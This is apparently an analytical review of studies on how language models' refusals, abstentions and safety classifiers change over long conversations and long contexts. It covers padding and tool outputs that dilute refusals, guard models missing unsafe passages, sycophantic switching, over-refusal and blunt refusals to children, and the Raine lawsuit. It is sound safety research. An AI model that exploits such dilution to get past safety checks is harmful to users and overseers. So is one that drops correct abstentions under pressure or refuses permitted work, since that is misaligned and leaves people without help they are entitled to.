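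Guo and colleagues first have the model choose between a target answer and one wrong option. If it picks the target, they offer another wrong option and ask whether it will keep its answer or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong options run out. In one version, the target is the correct answer. In the other, they remove the correct answer and make "None of the above" the target. They call this answer an abstention because the model should decline every other option.

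The score after T steps is the share of the n questions on which the model chose the target every time:

C_T = (1/n) Σᵢ Πₜ 1(model's choice on question i at step t = target)

The term 1(...) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a single switch makes the whole product for that question 0.

Guo and colleagues tested 17 models on three sets of questions. One of these is MedQA, which comes from the United States medical licensing exam. On MedQA, average accuracy was 57.4% when the models saw all the options at once and 41.0% when the options arrived one by one, a fall of 16.4 points. For abstention, Guo and colleagues report a fall of 32.4 points, to 25.0%. The four strongest models did better than average on both, but all of them held an abstention less well than a correct answer:

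| Model (MedQA) | Correct with all options at once | Kept the correct answer to the end | Kept the abstention to the end | Took a wrong suggestion after abstaining | Took the right suggestion after abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 69.5% | 4.2% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 41.0% | 15.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4% | 70.8% | 33.8% | 28.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 32.7% | 38.5% | 91.8% |
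| Average of 17 models | 57.4% | 41.0% | 25.0% | 36.3% | 65.7% |

The last two columns come from a separate two-step test. Each model first abstained correctly and was then offered either another wrong option or the right one. GPT-5.2 nearly always told the two apart. GPT-4o accepted more of the wrong options. On a harder set of real cases, it accepted 53.0% of them, compared with 20.1% for GPT-5.2.

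The 32.4-point fall is probably too large. The abstention results have exactly the same starting rates as the accuracy results for every model and question set, so the fall seems to compare how often a model kept abstaining with how often it had found the correct answer when there was one. Guo and colleagues also report that Llama 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B abstained at about chance level or below when they saw all the wrong options together, which doesn't fit starting rates above 70%. Comparing the final rates is safer. These were 41.0% for a correct answer and 25.0% for an abstention.

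Even these partly measure the first step, because a model that chooses wrongly there has also failed. GPT-5.2 took a wrong suggestion only 4.2% of the time after it had abstained once. On a question with five options, three more suggestions at that rate would remove about 12% of its abstentions. It finished at 69.5%, so it must have abstained on only about 79% of questions at first. If so, about two thirds of its failures came at the first step, before the user made any further suggestions.

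The 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3 also lower the averages considerably. All three finished at about 6% on both tests. A model that tossed a coin at each of four steps would finish at 6.25%, so these models may have been answering the stick-or-switch question almost at random. Without them, the average fall in accuracy on MedQA is about 7.5 points instead of 16.4.

Part of that remaining fall may be unrelated to agreeing with the user. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports tests of eight models on coding, database, mathematics and other tasks. Spreading a task over several turns lowered accuracy by 36.3 points on average, and adding a neutral clarification lowered it by another 4.43, even though the clarification didn't change the task or the correct answer.

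### How far abstention resembles refusal

The medical results are relevant here because abstaining and refusing both withhold what the user asks for, and a later message can reverse either decision. But a model abstains because none of the answers seems right, whereas it may refuse even when it knows the answer. When GPT-4o drops "None of the above" for a wrong diagnosis, it makes a medical mistake, but the test doesn't show that it has become more willing to cause harm. Guo and colleagues also introduce a new option at each step, which is sometimes a good reason to reconsider, while a user who keeps pressing for weapons information offers no such reason.

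Jordan's experiments show that models can treat abstentions and refusals very differently. Jordan first had each model refuse an extreme version of a question and then asked a milder one. When the questions called for criticism of an institution, Claude Opus 5 answered the milder one 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when Jordan asked it without the extreme version first. Most refusals to criticise an institution were based on a lack of evidence, which makes them close to abstentions. The same sequence lowered Opus 5's compliance by 13.3 points on requests it had refused in public safety tests, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code.

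Jordan also rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of them on every attempt. The kind of content requested mattered far more than the topic. Abstention tests don't include requests for anything a person could use to do harm, so their results are a fair guide to whether a model will keep saying "I can't tell" when a patient repeatedly suggests diagnoses, but a poor one to whether it will keep withholding a dangerous procedure.

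## Ordinary conversations in which models grow or stay too cautious

A model can also become more cautious when nobody is pressuring it. Jordan found that compliance fell after a harmless factual question, and very sharply for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a critical opinion of an institution 29.8% of the time when Jordan asked directly, but only 0.3% of the time after the factual question. Compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5% for GPT-5 mini and from 58.8% to 41.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

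The drop may not occur with other kinds of request. All 60 questions ask the model to name an institution that deserves some accusation, and Jordan kept only those that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. A factual opening may also lead a model to hold its next answer to a factual standard, which a personal opinion about the worst institution can't meet.

### When a harmless request looks harmful

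A model may also be too cautious from the start because it misreads the request. Someone might ask how to impersonate a celebrity on Instagram, get a refusal, and then explain that she is studying parody accounts for a marketing course. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CarryOnBench, which measures how well models recover from such a misreading. It has 398 opening requests that look harmful, each with a harmless purpose that the user doesn't mention at first.

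Gemini 3 Flash writes the user's later messages, following a fixed plan for what each one does. Some messages clarify the request by explaining its purpose, asking again with the purpose included, or moving to a related harmless question. Others complain about the refusal or reword the request without giving a reason. Some add nothing, such as "Hmm, let me think" or "I see, okay". Each conversation has 4 to 12 messages, including two to six replies from the model. Two thirds of the conversations include at least one clarification. Each of the 14 models went through about 5,970 conversations.

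To score usefulness, Zheng and colleagues wrote a checklist for each request, with an average of 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose. They removed items that could help someone do harm. If C is the checklist and Sₜ is the set of items that reply t covers, the usefulness of a conversation with T replies is

U = |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S_T| / |C|

so an item counts only once, however often the model repeats it. GPT-5.2 rates the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, where 4 or more means that the reply contains prohibited content. The conversation as a whole gets the score of its worst reply.

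| Model | Useful: first reply | Useful: purpose stated at the start | Useful: conversation without clarification | Useful: conversation with clarification | Harmful: first reply | Harmful: conversation with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 31.4% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
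| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 15.3% | 52.5% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.2% | 35.7% | 17.8% | 37.0% | 13.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

The "useful" columns give the share of the checklist covered, and the "harmful" columns give the share of conversations that scored 4 or more.

With clarification, the 14 models covered between 37.0% and 75.2% of the checklist. Thirteen of them did better than when the user stated the purpose in the first message, but that comparison favours the longer conversations, because several replies can cover more items than one. A fairer comparison uses conversations of the same length, in which the models covered an average of 60% with clarification and 35% without it.

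Models stay cautious when the user gives them no reason to change, and this is not obviously a mistake. In the threshold formula, h is the model's estimate of the harm in a request. An explanation of the user's purpose gives the model grounds to lower h, but a complaint does not. Compared with the model's average reply, replies covered 16.4 points more of the checklist when the user explained their purpose and 7.1 points less when the user complained or reworded the request. The harmfulness of replies to complaints and reworded requests did not fall.

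Replies to "I see, okay" scored even lower, at 16.1 points below average. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that models become more cautious when users disengage. A simpler explanation is that "I see, okay" doesn't ask for anything, so the reply has little to cover.

Caution also shows little sign of building up. The average first reply covered 24% of the checklist. Without clarification, coverage dropped to 17% at the second reply and then stayed flat, whereas growing caution should have made it keep falling.

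### Why an early refusal gave no lasting protection

Zheng and colleagues also grouped the conversations by how useful the first reply was. Conversations that began with a "hard refusal", a reply that covered nothing on the checklist, reached 48.4% of it after clarification. But they also ended up about as harmful as conversations in which the model had helped from the start, with average scores of 3.0 to 3.3. A few harmless explanations were enough to overcome a genuine refusal, whereas in the cybersecurity test an invented refusal made later compliance less likely.

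The result is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. A conversation's worst score can only rise as replies accumulate, which pushes all the groups upwards. The grouping also depends on usefulness, so a first reply that helped with the harmful reading and covered nothing on the checklist would count as a hard refusal. The first reply also still matters somewhat. In a regression across all the conversations, each extra point of harmfulness in the first reply was associated with 0.56 extra points in the final score, partly because the first reply can itself set the worst score.

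The harm judge's instructions include a request and a reply but no separate statement of the user's purpose. The judge may therefore have scored some replies as more harmful for giving the marketing student what she legitimately needed.

All the users in CarryOnBench are harmless by design, so it can't show how often a model should believe an explanation. That depends on who else would send the same message:

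odds of harm after the message = odds before × P(message | harmful purpose) / P(message | harmless purpose)

Suppose that 5% of people who send an ambiguous request intend harm. If half of the harmless users explain themselves after a refusal but only a quarter of the harmful ones invent an explanation, about 2.6% of those who explain intend harm. If the harmful users invent explanations just as often as the harmless ones explain themselves, the share stays at 5%.

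A model can avoid much of this problem by giving help that suits the stated purpose but is of little use for anything else. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to this. Clarification made its help more than twice as useful as in its first reply, while the share of conversations with prohibited content rose by only 4.3 percentage points, compared with 55.6 points for Qwen3-Next-80B.

### Blunter answers to children

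Models can also become more cautious in ways that keep the content safe but make the answer worse for the person asking. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents KIDBench, a test of how models answer children aged 7 to 11. In its multi-turn part, Gemma 4-31B plays a child who asks five questions in a row. Arif and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 scenarios, such as a child who has heard older pupils use an unfamiliar phrase, with and without an instruction that gave the child's age.

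DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores each answer from 1 to 5 on content safety, fit to the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and boundary-setting. Qₜ is the average of the five scores for answer t. Arif and colleagues then fit a straight line to the scores, with a separate starting level for each conversation:

Qₜ = β₀ + β₁t + error

The degradation slope is −β₁, so a positive slope means quality falls. The peak drop, Q₁ − min(Q₂, Q₃, Q₄, Q₅), reached 0.959 points for the worst model. The slope is the better guide to a trend, because the lowest of four later scores will often be below the first even if quality only varies at random.

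| Model (age not given) | Content safety | Emotional support | All five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.056 | 0.307 | 0.198 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.067 | 0.292 | 0.180 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.033 | 0.202 | 0.124 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.170 | 0.149 | 0.143 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 0.188 | 0.069 | 0.110 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 0.028 | −0.020 | −0.022 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.018 | −0.010 | −0.041 |

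These figures are points lost per answer, so between the first answer and the fifth, Llama 3.3-70B lost about 1.2 points for emotional support but only 0.2 for content safety. Arif and colleagues attribute the overall decline mainly to more generic refusals and less emotional support, especially in the Llama models. The scores fit this explanation because, under the judge's instructions, a bare refusal can score well on safety but not on support or guidance.

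Qwen 3-8B shows the opposite pattern. It lost about 0.75 points for content safety and less than 0.3 for emotional support, which looks more like falling caution. Averaging over all the models would hide this difference. The three Llama models also date from 2024, and several newer models barely changed. Giving the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly change how fast they fell.

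Some increase in refusals is appropriate here, since the simulated child's questions gradually lead towards explanations unsuitable for the age group. The problem is that the refusals are blunt. A child who asks an awkward fifth question still needs a kind answer and perhaps a suggestion to talk to a teacher. The long conversation isn't the only cause, since in the single-question part of KIDBench, 83.8% of replies to questions about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance when nothing indicated that a child was asking.

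The scores come from one AI judge that Arif and colleagues did not calibrate directly against expert ratings. In a sample of the simulated questions, human annotators found 70% clearly childlike and another 26% childlike with minor problems.

### Lost context and changing questions

Refusals can rise over a conversation without the model becoming more cautious. One example is MS-XSB, a test of over-refusal from *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025). It has 30 scenarios with 20 requests each, and every request is safe within its scenario. In one, a user learning German asks for translations of sentences such as "How can I buy weapons on the dark web?"

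DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 70% of the first five requests and 56% of all 20. These are running averages, so compliance over the last 15 requests must have been about 51%. Qwen2-VL's running average fell from just under 40% to 27% over the same span.

But the model receives the scenario only with the first request. After that, it receives the new request and at most four of its own recent replies, so by the sixth request its first reply is no longer included either. A question about buying weapons may then come with little sign that the user wants a translation, and refusing it can be reasonable given what remains in the model's context.

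Yuan and colleagues also ran the test without the earlier replies. Full refusals stayed about the same or fell slightly for DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2-VL, and rose sharply for DeepSeek-Coder. If earlier refusals had been making the models much more cautious, removing the replies should have had a clearer effect. The comparison isn't decisive, because those replies also contained what remained of the scenario. MS-XSB is therefore better evidence of what happens when software drops important context than of sensitization.

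In other cases, the questions change. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial model. For roughly the first 30 exchanges, the model mostly answered normally, including detailed questions about the market for AI recruitment companies. Later, it increasingly declined to analyse its provider or talked about its own role and limits instead. Lee calls this "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, in which an animal or person stops trying after repeated events they can't control.

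Lee's case study covers one model, one user and one session of 86 exchanges. One passage mentions more than 50 sessions, but the analysis of refusals over time covers only one, and the discussion of limitations also describes a single session. Lee deliberately pressed the model about its contradictions, so this was not an ordinary conversation.

Sensitive questions became more common as the session went on, so refusals would have increased even if the model's threshold had stayed the same. Putting a question about the provider first, or the recruitment question last, would have helped to separate the effect of the questions from a change in the threshold. Lee fits a formula in which the chance of refusal depends on the gap between the pressure to avoid a topic and the ability to answer. The estimated gap rises gradually, but the method assumes gradual change, so the smooth rise adds little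 evidence. The case does show a model being more guarded about its own provider than about other companies, but this doesn't establish that it became more guarded over time.

### When caution should last

Some things a user reveals, most clearly suicidal thoughts, should affect the rest of the conversation. In September 2026, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined each suggestion to seek outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

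Every chatbot recommended outside help, almost always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it. The user declined ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the recommendation after an average of 9.94 of those, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

However, the number of recommendations measures only one kind of caution. The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject changed. GPT-5.6 Luna was still recommending help after an average of 8.17 declines and also asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the subject changed.

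Caution also depended on what the user had disclosed. The odds that a chatbot would return to the recommendation after the change of subject were about ten times higher if the user had expressed an intention to act than if the user had only expressed a passive wish to be dead. A stated intention to die is a good reason for lasting caution, because it is much more common among people in danger and a later question about medieval history doesn't cancel it. Asking an unnecessary question about safety also does far less harm than missing someone who needs help.

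Growing caution is much harder to justify when a user has only repeated or reworded a request, which is weak evidence of bad intent, as in the cybersecurity test. When a user gives a believable reason, a model that keeps refusing everything is ignoring relevant evidence. The reason doesn't have to be conclusive, because the model can still leave out details that would be dangerous if the user were lying.

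Even when lasting caution is justified, repeating the same words may not help. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users either escalate or leave. It recommends acknowledging the user's position and offering another way forward. In the suicide study, chatbots urged outside help in 8,818 replies after the user had declined it, but asked what was keeping the user from seeking it in only 173 of those replies. Nepal and colleagues point out that training for people who help others through a suicidal crisis centres on understanding those obstacles, although nobody has yet tested which kind of follow-up from a chatbot works best.

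## Long contexts without repeated requests

A context can become very long without anyone asking for the same thing twice. Someone pastes in a 300-page report and makes one request, or an agent fills its context with search results while it works on a single task. If models also become more lenient in these cases, length could explain much of their leniency in long conversations, and repetition would matter less.

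### One task and up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya and colleagues ran their padding experiment on AgentHarm, a set of benign and harmful tasks for agents with simulated tools, such as web search or an account for posting on X. The harmful tasks fall into categories such as fraud and disinformation. The researchers used the easiest version of the 44 public tasks, which spells out the steps and names the first tool to call, so that failures were more likely to come from the padding than from poor planning. They used a judge model to detect refusals and a checklist to score how much of each task the agent had completed.

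In the main test, the padding consisted of random tokens and came after the task description.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from about 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% by half or more at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit of 128,000 | Fell by 10 points |
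| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried |

It is unclear how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, but the results section describes it as "half as high" as at the start, which would be about 40%. The 40% figure is safer because the results section describes the plotted curve directly. If it is right, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast started with very different refusal rates and ended with about the same one. This may be a coincidence, but it would also fit replies that no longer depended much on the task.

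GPT-5's steady refusal rate is weak evidence about whether context length affects caution, because it was near the maximum from the start. It was also measured with a different judge. GPT-5 often declined by offering a harmless alternative, which the usual judge missed, so Hadeliya and colleagues used a stronger judge with stricter instructions.

### When the model can no longer do the task

GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level, and refusals explain only part of that. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, which alone would reduce the score to 63% of its original level. If the agent also did half as well on the tasks it didn't refuse, as its scores on benign tasks suggest, the score would fall to 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.32 of its original level. This matches the observed fall, but the estimate is rough because a refused task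 could still earn partial credit and refusals may account for some of the decline on benign tasks.

Grok 4 Fast's results are harder to interpret. The threshold formula assumes that a model either complies or refuses, but at 200,000 tokens Grok must often have done neither, since it could no longer complete even benign tasks. Its refusal rate and its score on harmful tasks both fell. Refusals can fall because an agent drifts off task or produces nonsense, even if it is no more willing to carry out harmful requests.

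GPT-4.1-nano has the reverse problem, as Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its extra refusals. The model may have processed 200,000 random tokens as corrupted input. Steadily growing caution would not explain why it refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000 while its performance kept declining. The content of the task still mattered to some extent, because refusals began to rise at shorter lengths for financial fraud and illegal activities than for other categories. This evidence is limited, however, because the 44 tasks are spread over eight categories, with only five or six in each.

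Refusals can rise with context length even when nothing harmful is involved. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, generated a reference book about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, and asked models about it with between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of the book in context. Some questions gave a false detail, such as the wrong diameter for a star, and asked whether it was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of these questions at 2,000 tokens, 70.4% at 64,000 and 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 15.4% at 2,000 tokens to 78.8% at 512,000, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.4% to 25.0%.

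These replies are closer to abstentions than to safety refusals, because no safety policy forbids discussing the diameter of an imaginary star. Haiku had not simply lost the ability to find facts, since every model still answered nearly all the plain recall questions correctly at 64,000 tokens.

Other models make up answers when given long documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), GLM 4.7's fabrication rate reached 46.73% at 200,000 tokens, while Qwen3-Next 80B's was 11.21%. So when two models' refusal rates move in opposite directions as the context grows, the cause may be what each model tends to do when it can no longer follow the context.

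### Refusals that come after the work has begun

A single refusal rate also doesn't show when the agent refused. Hadeliya and colleagues call a refusal immediate if it comes straight after the task description and delayed if the agent has already used at least one tool. In a delayed refusal, an agent might search for material about a politician and then refuse to post a fake story about him.

Only a small share of the refusals were delayed, but that share grew with longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that refuses late may already have gathered information or sent something it can't take back. A late refusal can be understandable when an innocent search leads to a harmful post, but the instructions in this test listed every step in advance, so the agent had what it needed to refuse at the start. The growing delay therefore suggests that the model was slower to recognise the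 harm, even where the total number of refusals stayed the same.

### The position of the request

Hadeliya and colleagues also tried putting the padding before the task. In that order, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast both deteriorated more slowly on harmful tasks, probably because the instructions were closer to the point where the model had to act on them. A long chat has the same order, with old messages first and the new request last. The main results come from tests with 200,000 tokens between the task and the work, which is more like a user making a request and then pasting in an enormous document. These results probably overstate how much an equally long chat would reduce a model's abilities.

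The kind of padding also mattered, at least for GPT-4.1-nano. The model completed the largest share of the harmful work when the padding was fiction, less with Wikipedia articles related to the task, even less with random tokens, and the least with descriptions of other tasks. Only these descriptions add further requests, some of them harmful. But the comparison measures completed work, so a lower score could mean more caution or just more confusion about which task to do.

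Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested newer models in a setting where the request also ends up further back as the context grows. They gave 11 models harmful requests paired with images, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. Each model answered either directly or with access to tools for enlarging the image, labelling its contents, reading text in it and running code. The tools added no new request.

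All 11 models refused harmful requests less often with tools. On average, the share they failed to refuse rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. It rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5V-Turbo had the largest rise, from 38.7% to 51.3%.

Takehi and colleagues think the tool outputs bury the harmful request, an effect they call context dilution. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it called no tools and became more common with each further call. This is weak evidence for dilution, because the model chooses how many calls to make, and a model that is about to refuse has no reason to make more of them, for example to enlarge the photograph.

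A better test put the original request and image back into the context just before the final answer. This made every model refuse more often and reduced failures by 7.6% on average. Takehi and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy, so the figure is presumably relative. That would be about 3 percentage points, or half of what the tools had added to the failure rate. Because the model read the harmful request twice, the gain could come from the repetition as well as from having the request closer to the answer.

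Another of their results fits the dilution explanation less well. When they replaced the enlarging tool with a fake one that returned the original image unchanged, the models still failed to refuse about 34% of requests. Seeing the original image again did not help, although seeing it together with the request did. Perhaps the wording of the request needs repeating, or perhaps using any tool leads a model to describe what it finds. Even when models with tools did refuse, 52.3% of their answers began with a description of the image.

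### Noticing harm without having to refuse

A model can fail to refuse because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and helps anyway. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested detection alone. They gave a model a numbered list of sentences, mostly from social media and Wikipedia comments, and asked for the numbers of those that were toxic, offensive or hateful. Because the task contained no harmful request to refuse, the model's answers depended on its assessment of harm, not its refusal threshold.

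They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, all small and now old, on lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens, and took the last two up to 30,000. Because they drew the sentences at random, they could change one property of the list at a time:

- **Dilution.** With the number of harmful sentences fixed, adding harmless ones made the models find fewer of the harmful ones.
- **Position.** Llama 3 found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third of the list and least reliably in the last third. The instruction came before the list, so early sentences were also closest to the instruction.
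- **Explicitness.** Open abuse was easier to spot than hints. When Qwen judged offensive sentences one at a time, it caught 86.6% of the explicit ones and 59.1% of the implicit ones.

The experiments also varied the share of harmful sentences. The abstract gives a range of 1% to 50%, but the settings listed in the method start at 5%. According to the abstract, performance was best at 25% and declined when harmful content was dominant, which could suggest that models stop detecting harm when there is a lot of it.

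The detailed results are closer to sensitization than to desensitization. The models found a growing proportion of the harmful sentences as the share of harmful sentences rose to 50%. Macro-F1, which averages a score for the harmful sentences with a score for the harmless ones, peaked at a share near 25% and then levelled off or fell because the models also began to flag more harmless sentences. Hits and false alarms both rose, so the models became more likely to call a sentence harmful as harmful sentences became more common.

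Precision, the share of flagged sentences that are harmful, also rose, but part of that rise occurred because harmful sentences made up more of the list. If a model always finds 90% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, only 14% of its flags are correct when 5% of the list is harmful. When 50% is harmful, 75% of its flags are correct, although the model is no better at telling the sentences apart. The share of harmful sentences found is better evidence because it does not automatically rise as harmful sentences become more common.

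The surrounding sentences also affected how many sentences the models flagged in total. When asked about sentences from a hate speech collection one at a time, Llama 3 flagged 71% of them, although only 38% were hateful. When the sentences were in a list, it flagged much closer to the true number but often picked the wrong ones. A model can therefore estimate roughly how much harm a long text contains without correctly identifying the harmful sentences.

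None of this shows what the same models would do with a harmful request in the middle of such a list.

### Length and dilution

Adding harmless text around a harmful passage makes the input longer and the harmful share smaller. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the effects of length and harmful share in 15 guard models, which are classifiers that screen messages to or from a chatbot. They placed an unsafe passage among harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total from about 250 words to about 32,000. The guards' detection rate fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. In a control, they filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe passage, so the entire input was harmful. Detection then fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%.

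So about 18 points of the 51-point fall would remain without dilution. Length may not explain even those 18 points, because the control repeats one passage many times and the repetition could confuse a classifier. The guards still classified harmless texts about as well at 32,000 words as at 250, so most were mainly failing to detect the harmful part rather than becoming erratic in general.

Chen and colleagues studied this in six of the guards by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of text contributes to a model's next step. Between the shortest and longest inputs, attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five, and the guards' preference for the answer "unsafe" fell with it. Neither fell when copies of the passage filled the context. Splitting a long text into pieces and checking each one separately restored much of the detection but took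 more computation.

A company that relies on a guard model may let more unsafe text through in long conversations even if its chatbot hasn't changed. The same weakness can affect safety tests. Llama Guard 4, which labelled the replies for Salmani and Lewis, detected 55.5% of unsafe passages at 250 words and 7.3% at 32,000. If its detection fell similarly in their long conversations, it missed some late unsafe replies and the real loss of safety was larger than they measured. Their conversations probably contained much more harmful text than a Wikipedia article does, which would limit the effect.

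### An explicit request inside a novel

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the padding test on newer chat models, with a control condition in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They inserted a plainly harmful request, word for word, at a random point in text from old books, followed by a neutral instruction to describe the procedure. They tested 100 requests on 15 models at three lengths. A reply counted as safe unless a judge model gave it the highest score for fulfilling the request.

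| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| Average of 15 models | 100% | 96% | 95% |

For most of these models, 64,000 tokens of unrelated text made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash alone accounts for about half of the average drop, and the other 14 models average 97%. Gemini 3 Flash's own drop is still serious, and it isn't visible in the average.

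Some of the replies behind these high rates may have been safe only because the model never found the request. When Fu and colleagues hid a benign request in the same way, GPT-OSS-20B recovered it 95% of the time with no added text and 75% at 64,000 tokens. The harmful requests were also blatantly harmful, so a small fall in the rate can reflect a large shift in log-odds. If GPT-4.1's true starting rate was 99%, a fall to 91% is a shift of about 2.3. The same shift would raise compliance with a borderline request from 50% to 91%.

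Even so, length alone probably doesn't explain why safe replies become less common under a persistent user. GPT-OSS-20B replied safely to 99% of explicit requests placed in 64,000 tokens of old books. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations about weapons, its rate of safe replies had fallen to 55% by the sixth reply. The requests and scoring differ, but six replies rarely come close to 64,000 tokens.

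## Long conversations with real users

People who talk to a chatbot for weeks or months not only lengthen its context but also return to the same worries, reveal things about themselves and respond to what the chatbot writes. The reliability of safeguards in long conversations became a public question in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI.

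### The Raine case and OpenAI's statement

Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents' lawyers allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had shown signs of risk years before he used the product.

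OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the parents sued, acknowledges that the company's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, but the training's influence on replies can weaken as the context fills with other material. OpenAI gave no figures and did not separate the effects of length, repetition and the model's own earlier replies.

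Based on their reading of OpenAI's system card (a safety report) for GPT-5, the parents' lawyers allege that GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in multi-turn dialogues. Part of that gap could come from harder requests in the multi-turn test.

The lawyers treat OpenAI's statement as an admission that safeguards wear down. But much of what they allege is that the system failed to become more cautious as evidence of danger built up, which is a different fault. ChatGPT's memory allegedly held Raine's age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". OpenAI's moderation software allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm but never stopped a conversation, and allegedly gave his last photograph a self-harm score of 0%, although he had been writing about suicide for months. A classifier that scores each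 item separately can make that mistake no matter how much the user has already revealed.

The software allegedly flagged two or three of Raine's messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April. Raine's use of ChatGPT also rose, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. Because the two increases are similar in size, the share of messages flagged may have hardly changed. A count of flags per person would have shown the escalation much more clearly than a rate per message.

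It is hard to tell from the complaint whether the conversation made the model less cautious, because Raine's questions also became more specific and OpenAI allegedly loosened its rules on suicide in February 2025. A laxer reply in March could have come from the new rules. In one exchange that month, ChatGPT first resisted a question and gave crisis resources, then answered after Raine offered a harmless-sounding reason. The quick change suggests that the stated reason mattered more than the preceding months of conversation.

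OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals is also inconclusive, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still give dangerous replies in between. Nepal and colleagues found that the number of recommendations measures only one kind of caution.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a court has since coordinated a number of similar cases into a single California proceeding. Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in October 2026.

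### A million words with Allan Brooks

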